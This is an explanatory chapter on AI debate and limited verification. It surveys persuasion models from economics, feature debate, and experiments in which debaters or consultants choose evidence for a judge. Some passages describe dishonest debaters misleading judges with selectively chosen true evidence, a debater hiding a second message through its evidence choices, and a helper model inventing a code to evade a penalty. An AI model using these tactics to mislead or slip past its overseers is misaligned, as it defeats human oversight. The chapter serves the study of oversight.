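The goal of the proofs so far is a protocol in which the honest side can win on every possible input. Economists usually set a weaker goal. In their models, the judge, called the listener or receiver, knows before anyone speaks how likely each state of the world is, and tries to be wrong as rarely as possible on average. *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) describes several of these models as work on limited verification because they specify which facts the listener can check.

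In the ledger dispute, Alice had to write a false number somewhere, and Bob could point to it. In some of the economists' models, nobody can show the listener anything false, but a speaker can still mislead by choosing what to show. For example, a landlord might show a visitor only the two dry rooms of a damp house. A visitor who assumes those rooms are typical will pay too much, but one who asks why the tour left out the cellar will do better.

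### Two debaters and two arguments

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a debate about five facts. Each fact favours either Alice or Bob, and whoever has at least three should win. Alice and Bob know all five facts. The listener knows none of them and has time for only two arguments. Each argument can only show that one fact favours the speaker, and debaters cannot lie. The listener announces in advance which arguments will win.

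Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts lead to a wrong decision. Suppose only Alice speaks. If she can win by showing any two facts in her favour, the listener is wrong in all ten cases where she has exactly two. A better rule requires her to show either two facts from 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. Any three favourable facts include a pair that qualifies, but only four of the ten possible pairs qualify, so the listener is wrong in only four cases.

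Bringing in Bob helps only if he speaks second.

| Who speaks | Fewest possible mistakes in 32 cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, with two arguments | 4 | 12.5% |
| Alice and Bob at the same time | 5 | 15.6% |
| Alice, then Bob | 3 | 9.4% |

The best rule for a debate in which Bob replies to Alice looks arbitrary.

| Alice shows fact | Bob wins only if he replies with fact |
|---|---|
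| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If Alice shows fact 1 and Bob replies with fact 3, he loses, although his fact is true and carries as much weight as hers. The listener infers that fact 2 favours Alice, because Bob would otherwise have shown it. The rule still picks the wrong winner when only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, favour Alice, because Bob then lacks the one reply that would beat her. It also picks the wrong winner when facts 1, 3 and 5 favour her, because Bob can answer each of them.

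People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 62 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had shown that it had declined in Amsterdam. The students could reply with good news from Brussels, Cairo, Manila or Mexico City, and 78% chose Brussels. A city's distance from Amsterdam has nothing to do with the question, but a speaker who cites a city farther away seems to admit that there is no good news from Brussels.

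The listener makes no mistakes if Alice may make a claim as well as show facts. She names three facts that she says favour her, and Bob wins only if he can show that one of them favours him. He can do this only if fewer than three facts favour her, in which case at least one on her list must favour him. The listener sees at most one fact, instead of two. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this version, which resembles a small cross-examination, only in passing because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments.

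### One speaker and one check

When only one side speaks, the listener can't avoid some mistakes. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who wants a request accepted whatever the facts are, and a listener who can check at most one of two facts. In one of their examples, a job applicant has had two previous employers, and the new employer has time to interview only one of them.

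Suppose the applicant's referees are two previous employers, each of whom would give the applicant a score between 0 and 1. Every pair of scores is equally likely, and the applicant deserves the job if the two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the applicant says can interview the first referee and hire if the score is at least 1/2, which is wrong a quarter of the time. The employer does better by letting the applicant choose the referee and hiring if that score is at least 2/3, which is wrong a sixth of the time.

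A third of the remaining errors are rejections of applicants with two decent scores, such as 0.6 and 0.6. The rest are acceptances of applicants with one excellent score and one terrible one, such as 0.8 and 0.1. In those cases, the employer correctly verified one score, but the applicant had chosen to show the higher one.

No rule can reduce the employer's chance of error below one sixth. Take three applicants with scores of (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), of whom only the first deserves the job. The other two can say whatever the first would say. An interview with the first referee exposes only the third applicant, and an interview with the second referee exposes only the second. So if all three say the same thing, the employer must either reject the deserving applicant or accept at least one of the others. If the employer decides partly at random, the chances of error for the three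 applicants still add up to at least one. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, after the shape the three cases make on a grid, and prove the limit of one sixth by finding enough separate trios like this one. The argument is related to the identical-transcript argument, but applies to a listener who can check one of two facts.

With two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time, whatever the listener believed beforehand. If few requests are justified, the listener can reject them all. Otherwise, they can ask for a full account and check one part at random.

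To minimize errors, the listener sometimes has to choose at random which fact to check. Suppose there are three yes-or-no facts, all eight combinations are equally likely, and a request is justified if at least two of the facts are true. The speaker names two facts as true, and the listener checks one of them at random. A speaker with only one true fact, which happens in three of the eight combinations, succeeds half the time, so the listener is wrong in 3/16 of cases, or about 19%. If the speaker can predict which fact the listener will check, the lowest possible error rate is 25%.

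Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that, with two facts and a finite number of cases, the listener doesn't have to make a binding promise to follow the best rule. There is an equilibrium in which the listener still chooses to follow it after hearing the speaker.

### When one random check reveals everything

A single random check can sometimes reveal all the facts, even without an opponent. In an example from *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019), a firm hiring a programmer can test maths or coding, but not both. The candidate wants the firm to think the sum of the two skills is as high as possible.

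The firm asks the candidate what share of their total skill is maths, and uses the answer as the probability of giving the maths test. Suppose the candidate has 6 points of maths and 3 of coding. The honest answer is two thirds, so the firm tests maths with a probability of two thirds and coding otherwise. Whichever skill it tests, the firm can work out the other from the result and the candidate's answer. For example, if it finds 6 points of maths, coding must be 3.

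If the candidate claims to be equally good at both, half the time the firm tests maths, finds 6 and infers a total of 12, and half the time it tests coding, finds 3 and infers a total of 6. The average is 9, which is the true total. If the candidate claims that 90% of the total is maths, the firm usually infers a total of about 6.7 and occasionally 30, and the average is again 9. Since no lie raises the average, the candidate may as well tell the truth.

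The same idea works for any number of facts whose values add up. The listener checks each claim with a probability equal to its share of the total value. Suppose a speaker claims 1,000 facts worth one point each, and one claim is false. The lie raises the speaker's score from 999 to 1,000 if it goes unchecked, but the listener has a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking it, and a speaker caught lying gets nothing. The expected score is 0.999 × 1,000, or 999, the same as the speaker would get by being honest.

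Carroll and Egorov then ask which other rewards allow the listener to learn everything. The answer depends on how the facts combine. A reward is submodular if improving one skill adds less, or at any rate no more, when the other skill is already high. An example is a salary that depends only on the better of the two skills. A reward is supermodular if improving one skill adds more when the other is high, as when the salary depends on the weaker skill. With two skills, full learning is possible exactly when the reward for any pair of skills is no more than the sum of the rewards for having each of them alone:

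V(maths, coding) ≤ V(maths, 0) + V(0, coding)

For the candidate with 6 and 3 points, the three cases are as follows.

| What the firm pays for | Reward for both skills | Rewards for each skill alone | Can one check reveal everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 9 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Yes |
| The better skill (submodular) | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Yes |
| The weaker skill (supermodular) | 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | No |

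If the firm bases pay on the candidate's better skill, it only has to test whichever skill the candidate says is higher. If it bases pay on the weaker skill, a candidate who can't code at all gains by claiming to code well, unless the firm always tests coding. For the same reason, the firm would also always have to test maths, but it can't test both.

A verdict often resembles the weaker-skill case. If a request is justified only when two facts are both true, the speaker gets nothing for one true fact and the full benefit for two, so the condition fails. This is why Glazer and Rubinstein's listener makes mistakes while Carroll and Egorov's programmer has no reason to lie. If 1,000 facts must all be true, a speaker who has 999 of them is certain to lose by telling the truth, but will almost certainly win by lying about the last one. The random check still has only one chance in 1,000 of finding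 the lie, but the speaker now gains far more by lying.

### A seller who points to the best features

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025, revised March 2026) studies a buyer deciding whether to buy a product at a fixed price. The product has several features, each good or bad, and the seller wants the sale whatever the features are. If the buyer can't check anything, the seller's words have no influence. If the buyer can check one feature, the seller can influence which one the buyer checks, for example by pointing to the two best features without saying whether they are good. The buyer then checks one of those two at random and buys only if it is good.

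In Ball and Gao's numerical example, a product has four features and is worth one unit of money for each good one. The number of good features is equally likely to be anything from zero to four.

| What the seller recommends | Chance of a sale | Highest price at which this works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the buyer picks a feature at random | 50% | 3.00 |
| The best three features | 60% | 2.33 |
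| The best two features | 70% | 2.00 |
| The best feature | 80% | 1.67 |

A good result proves less when the recommendation is narrower. At higher prices, the buyer would ignore a narrow recommendation and check one of the other features.

At a price of 1.5, a buyer who checks the best feature buys every product with at least one good feature, even though products with only one aren't worth the price. This buyer is wrong about one product in five. A buyer who checks a random feature is also wrong about one in five, but loses slightly more from these mistakes because they include passing up some of the best products.

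Ball and Gao also prove a limit on how well one check can distinguish similar products. If a product with j good features sells with a certain probability, one with j − 1 good features must sell with at least (j − 1)/j of that probability. For example, if a product with ten good features always sells, one with nine must sell at least 90% of the time. This is because the seller of the worse product can make the same claims, and the buyer will notice only by checking the missing feature.

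This limit is severe when there are many facts. Suppose a claim is true if at least 501 of 1,000 facts support it. A listener who can check one fact, and who always accepts a claim with 501 supporting facts, must also accept one with 500 at least 99.8% of the time. Against a lone speaker, each extra check adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the listener's chance of catching this lie, so five checks would catch it at most about 1% of the time. An opponent who can see all the facts needs only one check to expose it.

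Ball and Gao find similar equilibria when the buyer can check several features. The seller recommends a group of features, and the buyer checks as many of them as possible and buys if enough are good. Recommending a larger group again works at higher prices. Letting the buyer choose each check after seeing the result of the last one doesn't change the range of prices at which these equilibria exist.

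### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey built a model called feature debate to study two AI debaters who can only reveal facts. The image experiment in the 2018 debate paper inspired the model. Its world consists of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability. The debate has four steps.

1. Both debaters see all the features, and each states an answer.
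2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed N.
3. The judge works out the average of the correct answer over all the worlds that fit the 2N revealed features, weighted by how likely each world was beforehand.
4. Each debater's reward is the distance between the judge's average and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between the judge's average and the debater's own answer.

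Statisticians call the judge's average a posterior mean. The debaters don't lie about features, because the judge can verify one feature per debate and an opponent would point to the lie. But the judge doesn't consider why the debaters chose those features, and treats them as if they had been picked at random.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the judge always learns the exact answer. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, so neither gains by stating a wrong answer.

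If the answer depends on even one more feature than each debater can reveal, the debate can fail completely. Suppose each debater can reveal ten features, and a machine is safe only if all eleven of its parts are sound. Every part is sound, but the judge starts out believing that sound parts are extremely rare. The honest debater reveals ten sound parts, and the other debater reveals only irrelevant features, such as the colour of the paint. The judge still thinks the eleventh part is almost certainly faulty and gives an answer close to 0, although the machine is safe and the right answer is 1.

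Kovařík and Carey describe two further ways for such a debate to go wrong. In the first, the dishonest debater stalls by revealing a rare problem, such as a crack in a beam, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally rare fix, such as a steel plate over the crack. If each fix takes several facts to explain, the honest debater can run out of time. In the second, the judge becomes almost certain after every argument and changes sides each time.

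They also suggest that if swapping the order of the debaters changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Suppose the judge would end at 0.3 with one order and at 0.7 with the other. Both answers are then equally good for the debaters, and at least one must be wrong by 0.2 or more.

Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, whatever order the facts come in, and each debater does best by revealing its strongest facts first. The judge's final error depends only on the balance of the evidence that neither debater had time to reveal.

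A judge who hears only a few facts can be badly misled even when all of them are true. Suppose the judge starts with even odds between Alice and Bob. Five facts support Alice, and each doubles the odds in her favour. A hundred facts support Bob, and each raises the odds in his favour by only 10%. All the evidence together favours Bob by about 430 to 1. But if each debater can reveal only five facts, the judge ends up favouring Alice by about 20 to 1, which means being about 95% sure of the wrong side. Bob would need to reveal 37 facts to outweigh Alice's five.

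The last result covers a judge who can take in only a little information at a time, so that each argument reveals a single binary digit of one feature. The debate can still come close to the truth quickly if later features matter less and less, with each one having at most half the influence of the one before. If the correct answer can differ by at most L between worlds, the error is at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋

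where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. When L is 1, this is about 3% after 25 arguments each and 0.1% after 100. A judge who hears only some of the facts can therefore do well if the rest matter little, but not if any one of them could reverse the answer.

### The parity of 1,000 bits

The extreme case of a question where every fact matters is whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s, known as its parity. Suppose a fair coin decides each of 1,000 bits. After seeing 999 of them, the judge in a feature debate is as unsure as at the start, because the last bit has a 50% chance of changing the answer. Unless each debater has time to reveal all 1,000 bits alone, both do best by answering "one half", which is always wrong because the number of 1s is either odd or even.

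Under cross-examination, the judge can tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even by checking only one bit. Alice records after each bit whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. If her final answer is false, Bob names a line where her record doesn't match the bit, and the judge checks that bit.

The judge is no more capable in cross-examination than in feature debate, where a bit affects the verdict only if someone reveals it. In cross-examination, every bit can affect the verdict because Alice makes a claim about each one, and the judge treats the 999 claims that Bob doesn't dispute as conceded.

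Kovařík and Carey recognised that their model left this out. They write that high-level claims, and rules that hold debaters to their earlier statements, "seem critical for the success of debate." Glazer and Rubinstein's example with five facts illustrates the same point, since letting Alice claim three facts at once removed every mistake.

### Who should choose the fact

In most of these models the listener is perfectly rational. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested 192 people at the University of Nottingham in a laboratory version of the 2004 persuasion game. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver saw one of the cards and then accepted or rejected the hand. A hand was good if its cards added up to at least 11. The receiver earned a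 point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, while the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted.

The sender chose which card to show in half of the sessions, and in the other half the receiver chose after hearing the sender's claims. In theory, the best equilibrium for the receiver is equally good in both versions. In that equilibrium, the receiver accepts exactly the hands that contain a 7, 8 or 9, and so decides correctly for 66 of the 81 possible hands, or 81%.

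| | Sender chooses the card | Receiver chooses the card |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers' decisions that were right | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| Best possible, given how senders behaved | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| Bad hands with a 7, 8 or 9 that receivers accepted | 68% | 44% |
| Bad hands without one that receivers accepted | 14% | 23% |

The share of right decisions did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.641). Receivers would have been right 56% of the time by always rejecting, so one card and some unreliable talk helped them considerably in both versions.

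Senders told the truth about fewer than 20% of their bad hands. When they claimed a good hand and could choose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96% of the time and typically exaggerated the other. Receivers who could choose checked the higher claim only 65% of the time and the lower one otherwise. This made it easier to catch a sender with one high card and one low card, but also made receivers more lenient towards weak hands, because they usually accepted a card that matched the claim. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

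Receivers seem to have allowed for the way the card was chosen. For cards from 3 to 7, they were significantly less likely to accept when the sender had picked the card than when they had picked it themselves. The judge in feature debate never makes this correction. But the receivers didn't adjust enough. When the sender chose, a receiver who accepted only if the sender claimed a good hand and the visible card was at least 7 would have been right 82.2% of the time. When the receiver chose, one who checked the higher claim and accepted only if it was true and at least 7 would have been right 84.8% of the time.

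Burdea and colleagues conclude that receivers lose nothing by letting the sender choose. For AI debate, this is encouraging but limited evidence. Each version had only eight independent groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The receivers also knew exactly what the sender had to choose from, and guessing what the second card must be like is easier than guessing what a debater has left out of a long document. The senders also had no opponent who could have shown the other card.

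### What a correct verdict leaves open

In all of these models, a debate succeeds if the listener reaches the right decision. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater may also want the listener to believe something else. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and the debater who says so deserves to win. But that debater also wants the listener to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, and can choose evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also hints at neglect.

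The opponent has little reason to object, since the hint doesn't affect who wins. Checking the evidence wouldn't help either, because all of it is genuine. Holland and colleagues model this for the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate and show that a debater can convey information about a second question through small choices that barely change its chance of winning. Each choice may reveal very little, but the information accumulates over a long debate. They suggest also letting the opponent challenge a slant that persists across many rounds, which would give the judge more work.

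## Experiments with images seen a few pixels at a time

Kovařík and Carey based feature debate on an experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018, in which the debaters exchange no arguments and can only show the judge pixels. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 784 pixels in size. The judge is a small neural network that sees four or six of the pixels that aren't black and has to identify the digit.

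Irving and colleagues trained the judge network in advance on randomly chosen pixels, then froze it so that it couldn't learn from the debates. In each debate, both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other had to lie. They stated their digits, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. The judge scored every digit, and the debater whose digit had the higher score won.

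A search program, rather than a trained model, chose the debaters' moves. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge's scores to see how they would end. The debaters could therefore exploit any weakness in the judge, and the experiment approximates debate between nearly perfect players. Irving and colleagues ran separate games for each of the nine possible lies about an image, and credited the honest side with the image only if all nine lies failed.

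| Pixels the judge sees | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge does much better with pixels chosen in a debate than with random pixels, even though a liar chooses half of them. Irving and colleagues explain that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. In one of their examples, the digit is a 5 and the liar says it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

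Without precommitment, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so the honest debater has to rule out nine alternatives with two or three pixels. If the image is a 5 and the liar has already committed to "6", the honest debater only needs pixels that distinguish a 5 from a 6. The order of play also matters more without precommitment. With four pixels, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second, compared with 83.8% and 86.7% with precommitment.

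The lies that worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because debaters could show only non-black pixels. An 8 has lines that a 5 lacks, so the best way to refute the lie would be to show a black pixel where one of those lines should be, but the rules didn't allow that. If they are right, some of the judge's mistakes came from a limit on the kind of evidence it could see rather than the amount.

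### What two more pixels add

In this game, having debaters choose the pixels improves the judge's accuracy much more than adding two pixels does. A judge who sees four pixels from a debate is right 85.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a judge who sees six random pixels. Going from four pixels to six raises accuracy by 11.2 percentage points when the pixels are random, but by only 3.7 points in debate with precommitment.

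The two extra pixels still helped the judge in debate. With precommitment, the judge was already right most of the time, so accuracy had less room to improve, but the extra pixels removed about 25% of its mistakes, compared with about 22% when the pixels were random. Without precommitment, they raised the honest side's win rate by 14.7 points, more than they raised accuracy with random pixels. Irving and colleagues tested only two pixel budgets, with a separately trained judge for each, which is too little to show how accuracy grows with the number of pixels.

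### The missing adviser

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with showing the judge random pixels. Debate could have done better because the debaters opposed each other, or simply because someone who could see the image chose the pixels. To tell these explanations apart, the experiment would have needed a comparison in which a single helpful adviser chose all the pixels.

Choosing pixels well can help a lot even without an adviser who sees the image. In *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), a program starts with a blank MNIST image and chooses each new pixel based on those it has already seen. With ten pixels, it identifies nearly 90% of the digits, roughly ten percentage points more than the best competing method. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from 2018, because the program could choose black pixels and its classifier was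 trained together with the part that chose the pixels. But it shows that a judge can get most digits right from about 1% of the image without any debate.

If the judge can learn, a helpful adviser creates a different problem, because the two can develop a code that replaces evidence. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes an adviser who shows a judge part of a picture of either a boat or an island. The adviser can show sea whenever there is a boat and sky whenever there is an island, and the judge soon learns the code. The judge is then always right, even though both kinds of picture contain sea and sky, so neither is evidence of a boat or an island.

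Wäldchen and colleagues produced this effect with census data, allowing the helper to show the judge one fact per person. They trained the judge to accept only men and penalised the helper for revealing anyone's sex. The helper switched to showing education for men and working hours for women, and the judge used the choice of fact to tell men from women. The researchers then added an adversary that tried to fool the judge, and trained the judge to resist it. This code stopped working because the adversary could use it too. The helper went back to revealing people's sex, and when the penalty for this was higher, accuracy fell to about 45%, close to chance.

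In that design, the judge sees facts from either the helper or the adversary, without knowing which. In a debate it sees facts from both, and Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which this lets a code still work. Each item is a pair of numbers, such as (3, 4) in one class and (3, 2) in the other. A 3 in first place occurs once in each class, so it doesn't indicate the class on its own. But if the honest debater always reveals the smaller number, a 3 must have come from (3, 4), because for (3, 2) it would have revealed the 2. The judge gets the right answer whatever the opponent reveals. Accuracy in a debate therefore doesn't prove that the revealed facts support the verdict. The judge in the 2018 experiment couldn't have learned such a code, because its training ended before the first debate.

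### Debate against consultancy with a frozen judge

In August 2026, researchers rebuilt the image experiment with a consultant as well as debaters. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each of which has ten classes. They also made a harder version of each dataset by "whitening" the images, which removes the simplest statistical differences between the classes, making six datasets in all. They divided every image into 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them.

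The consultant sees the whole image but isn't rewarded for naming the correct class. It picks the class and the four cells that make the judge most confident. In the debate version, Alice names a class, then she and Bob take turns choosing cells. She tries to raise the judge's confidence in her class, and he tries to lower it. Each chooses two cells, either both at once (the two-turn version) or one at a time (the four-turn version). With the frozen judge, a computer worked out perfect play by searching every possible game.

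On whitened FashionMNIST, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on who chose the four cells.

| Who chooses the four cells | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random cells) | 55.6% |
| A helper who supports the answer of a classifier that sees the whole image | 96.8% |
| A consultant who wants to be believed | 50.6% |
| Alice and Bob in the four-turn debate | 64.3% |

The judge sees the same amount of evidence in every row. With the best choice of cells, it is almost as accurate as a classifier that sees the whole image. It is slightly less accurate when a consultant with no incentive to be truthful chooses the cells than when they are chosen at random.

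Judge accuracy is how often the judge's own top class is correct. The researchers cared more about selection accuracy, which is how often the class named by Alice or the consultant is correct. It matters more because it measures the answers that developers would use after training. Selection accuracy still depends on the judge, because Alice names whichever class she can best defend and will lie if the judge is easier to convince of a lie than of the truth.

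The table shows selection accuracy with perfect play, next to two ways of using a classifier without any debaters.

| Dataset | Classifier that sees the whole image | Judge averaged over all sets of four cells | Consultancy | Four-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
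| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate beats consultancy on every dataset, by 4.8 to 22.9 points across the two-turn and four-turn versions. But the case for debate is weakened by a baseline that requires no skill in choosing evidence. The researchers had the judge look at all 58,905 possible sets of four cells in each image and averaged its opinions. This does about as well as debate on most of the datasets and better on half of them.

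To see why, the researchers varied the players' strength. A weak player picks at random from all its options, a stronger one picks at random from the best few, and a perfect one always takes the best. The weakest consultant names the class that does best over random cells, which amounts to averaging the judge's opinions. As the consultant gets stronger, its selection accuracy falls almost steadily on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 points in total. Debate's accuracy stays close to its starting level, and even at the best strength for each dataset, it never beats averaging by more than 2.9 points.

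The judge was trained on random cells, so a few unusual combinations could make it very confident of the wrong class. A strong consultant finds those combinations, but in a debate Bob chooses half the cells and can disrupt them. The researchers concluded that Bob was mainly preventing Alice from exploiting the judge's errors, rather than helping the judge reach answers it couldn't have reached by averaging its own predictions.

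With only four cells, giving two of them to Bob, who wants to undermine the case, also makes the evidence harder to read. A stronger Bob made Alice's answers slightly more honest on nearly all the datasets, but lowered the judge's accuracy. When each protocol was played at its best strength, judges were more accurate with a consultant than with debaters on four of the six datasets.

Averaging over random cells is unlikely to work so well outside these images. Most parts of a handwritten 7 look more like a 7 than like any other digit, so random cells tend to favor the correct answer. The researchers note that random lines from a book would rarely help to answer a particular question about it. Debate might therefore have a larger advantage over random evidence with documents than it had with these images, though these experiments can't show that.

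### What changes when the judge can learn

Irving and colleagues froze the judge because training it on debates means telling it the right answer after each one, and debate is meant for supervising AI on questions whose answers nobody knows. They thought training the judge together with the debaters would be a particularly bad test.

The 2026 researchers took the opposite view. The proofs about debate assume a judge whose only weakness is limited computing power and who knows that the opposing debaters chose the evidence. A judge trained on random cells treats carefully chosen ones as random. If debate beats consultancy with such a judge, that may be only because the judge is easier to fool when nobody objects. Training the judge on the protocol rules out that explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that it isn't a realistic way to supervise AI, because people can't be retrained at will.

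The researchers trained a new judge for each version of the game. At each step, the players did their best against the current judge, and the researchers then updated the judge's network towards the correct class. Searching every possible game at each step would have taken too long, so they limited the search to 1,296 options per image in every protocol. The consultant searched over sets of cells, and the debaters searched over ways the debate could go.

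The researchers also varied Bob's part in the debate. In the "asymmetric" version, he names no class and only attacks Alice's. In the "symmetric" version, he names a class right after she does. In the third, he names one only after the judge has seen all the cells. The results below are for MNIST, and those with debaters are for two-turn debate.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, claims hidden | Selection accuracy, claims hidden | Judge accuracy, claims visible |
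|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | Not reported | 94.4% |
| Debate, Bob only attacks | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Debate, Bob names a class early | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Debate, Bob names a class at the end | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |

Debate no longer has an advantage in these experiments. The judge did best with a consultant when it couldn't see which class the players had named, and all four protocols scored within about one point of each other when it could. On whitened FashionMNIST with the claims visible, the best debate setup had a selection accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 75.5% for consultancy. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, debate led 46.0% to 44.9%, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant. Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates in almost every setting, and the researchers found no clear explanation.

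When the judge could see the claims, it learned to accept nearly all of them. This can still keep the players honest, because the judge trusts a claim less when the cells contradict it. A player trying to convince the judge will therefore usually name a class that fits the image. People rely on the same kind of pressure when they follow an expert's advice unless something looks wrong.

To test whether the judge used the contest between the debaters, the researchers showed other judges the same cells without saying who had chosen each one. When the claims were hidden and Bob only attacked, this lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% in the two-turn debate and from 85.2% to 73.7% in the four-turn debate. Knowing who had chosen a cell therefore helped, though perhaps only because it helped the judge guess Alice's claim. When the judge could see her claim, hiding who had chosen the cells made little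 difference.

These results weaken the case that an opponent adds something to well-chosen evidence, but the task favored consultancy. For most of the images, the true class is also the easiest to defend. If honesty is already the consultant's best strategy, an opponent has little to correct. The researchers recommend checking whether this is so before comparing debate with consultancy, because an experiment that gives the consultant no reason to lie can't show much about how well debate protects against dishonesty.

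### When both debaters give the same answer

In the table, judge accuracy is only 58.4% in the debate where Bob names a class early, even though Alice names the right class 93.8% of the time. A frozen judge shown random cells scored slightly higher, at 60.6%.

The failure comes from the scoring. Alice's reward is the judge's confidence in her class minus its confidence in Bob's. Suppose she correctly says that a digit is a 7 and every other answer would lose. Bob does best by also saying 7, because the difference is then zero whatever happens next, so neither of them has any reason to show the judge informative cells. When the judge can see the claims, it can accept the 7, so the problem disappears from the last column.

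Irving and colleagues consider it an advantage that both debaters may argue for the same answer, since neither then has to lie. But if Bob agrees with Alice, she no longer needs convincing cells. Their experiment couldn't have this problem because it assigned one debater to lie. Forcing the debaters to disagree would also prevent it, but for open-ended questions there is no reliable way to decide whether two answers really differ. The 2026 researchers prefer to let Bob name his class after the last cell. Alice then still needs convincing cells, because Bob can pick any rival class that they have failed to rule out.

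### Arguments and unseen evidence

Players in these games can say nothing except the name of a class. The 2026 researchers suspect that when a judge is short of evidence, this limit matters less than it seems to. They think a judge with unlimited computing power could look at the cells and work out every argument the debaters might make about them, so arguments would mainly help a judge who has the facts but can't do all the reasoning.

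The researchers tried a very simple form of argument, in which a player could attach a 0 or a 1 to each cell it revealed. The symbols had no fixed meaning, so the judge and the players could develop their own code. In the two-turn debate, the symbols hardly changed judge accuracy, which went from 71.7% to 71.9% on whitened FashionMNIST and from 45.9% to 45.4% on CIFAR-10. Alice's symbols mostly repeated the class she had already named. Four bits with no agreed meaning are very different from an argument in English, and the researchers acknowledge that training may have failed to find a better use for them.

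Their view is convincing for arguments that only interpret what the judge has already seen. But debaters can make claims about evidence the judge hasn't seen, and no amount of computing power would let the judge infer those claims from four cells. The players in the 2018 and 2026 experiments can't make such claims, unlike the debaters in the one-pixel cat-or-dog game. In these two experiments, the judge therefore learns about a cell only by looking at it, as in feature debate.

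The image experiments therefore measure how much it helps to have somebody choose the evidence. They leave out the claims about unseen evidence that make a single check so powerful in the proofs. They still give good reason to report who chose the facts in any debate experiment, because a judge who checks four facts could be nearly always right or could be misled, depending on who chose them.

Language experiments also give some reason to doubt that arguments help mainly with reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports smaller gains for debate over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic than on questions about a hidden text.

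## Experiments with judges who see only quotes, or nothing

Many debate experiments that use language instead of pixels share one design. The debaters read a story several thousand words long, and the judge has to answer a question about it without reading it. The judge sees only what the debaters write and the passages they quote, and software confirms that each quote appears in the story.

The stories and questions usually come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading tests. Most of the stories are science fiction, so a judge can't easily answer from general knowledge. Careful readers with unlimited time answered each question, as did others who had only 45 seconds to skim the story. Debate researchers mostly use questions that all the careful readers answered correctly and most of the skimmers got wrong. They keep only the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers found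 most tempting.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes the usual rule for quotes. Debaters mark each quotation, and a program searches for it in the story. If the program finds it, the judge sees the quotation labelled "verified". Otherwise it is labelled "unverified", even if the debater only made a small copying error. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes.

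Verified quotes can support either answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives an example in which the judge must decide whether a family is travelling together to colonise new planets or to make money. One debater quotes a relative who looks forward to building a community and having many children. The other quotes the grandfather's boast about the hundred million dollars he made. Both quotes are genuine, and the judge can't see the rest of the story.

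### Judges who could skim the story

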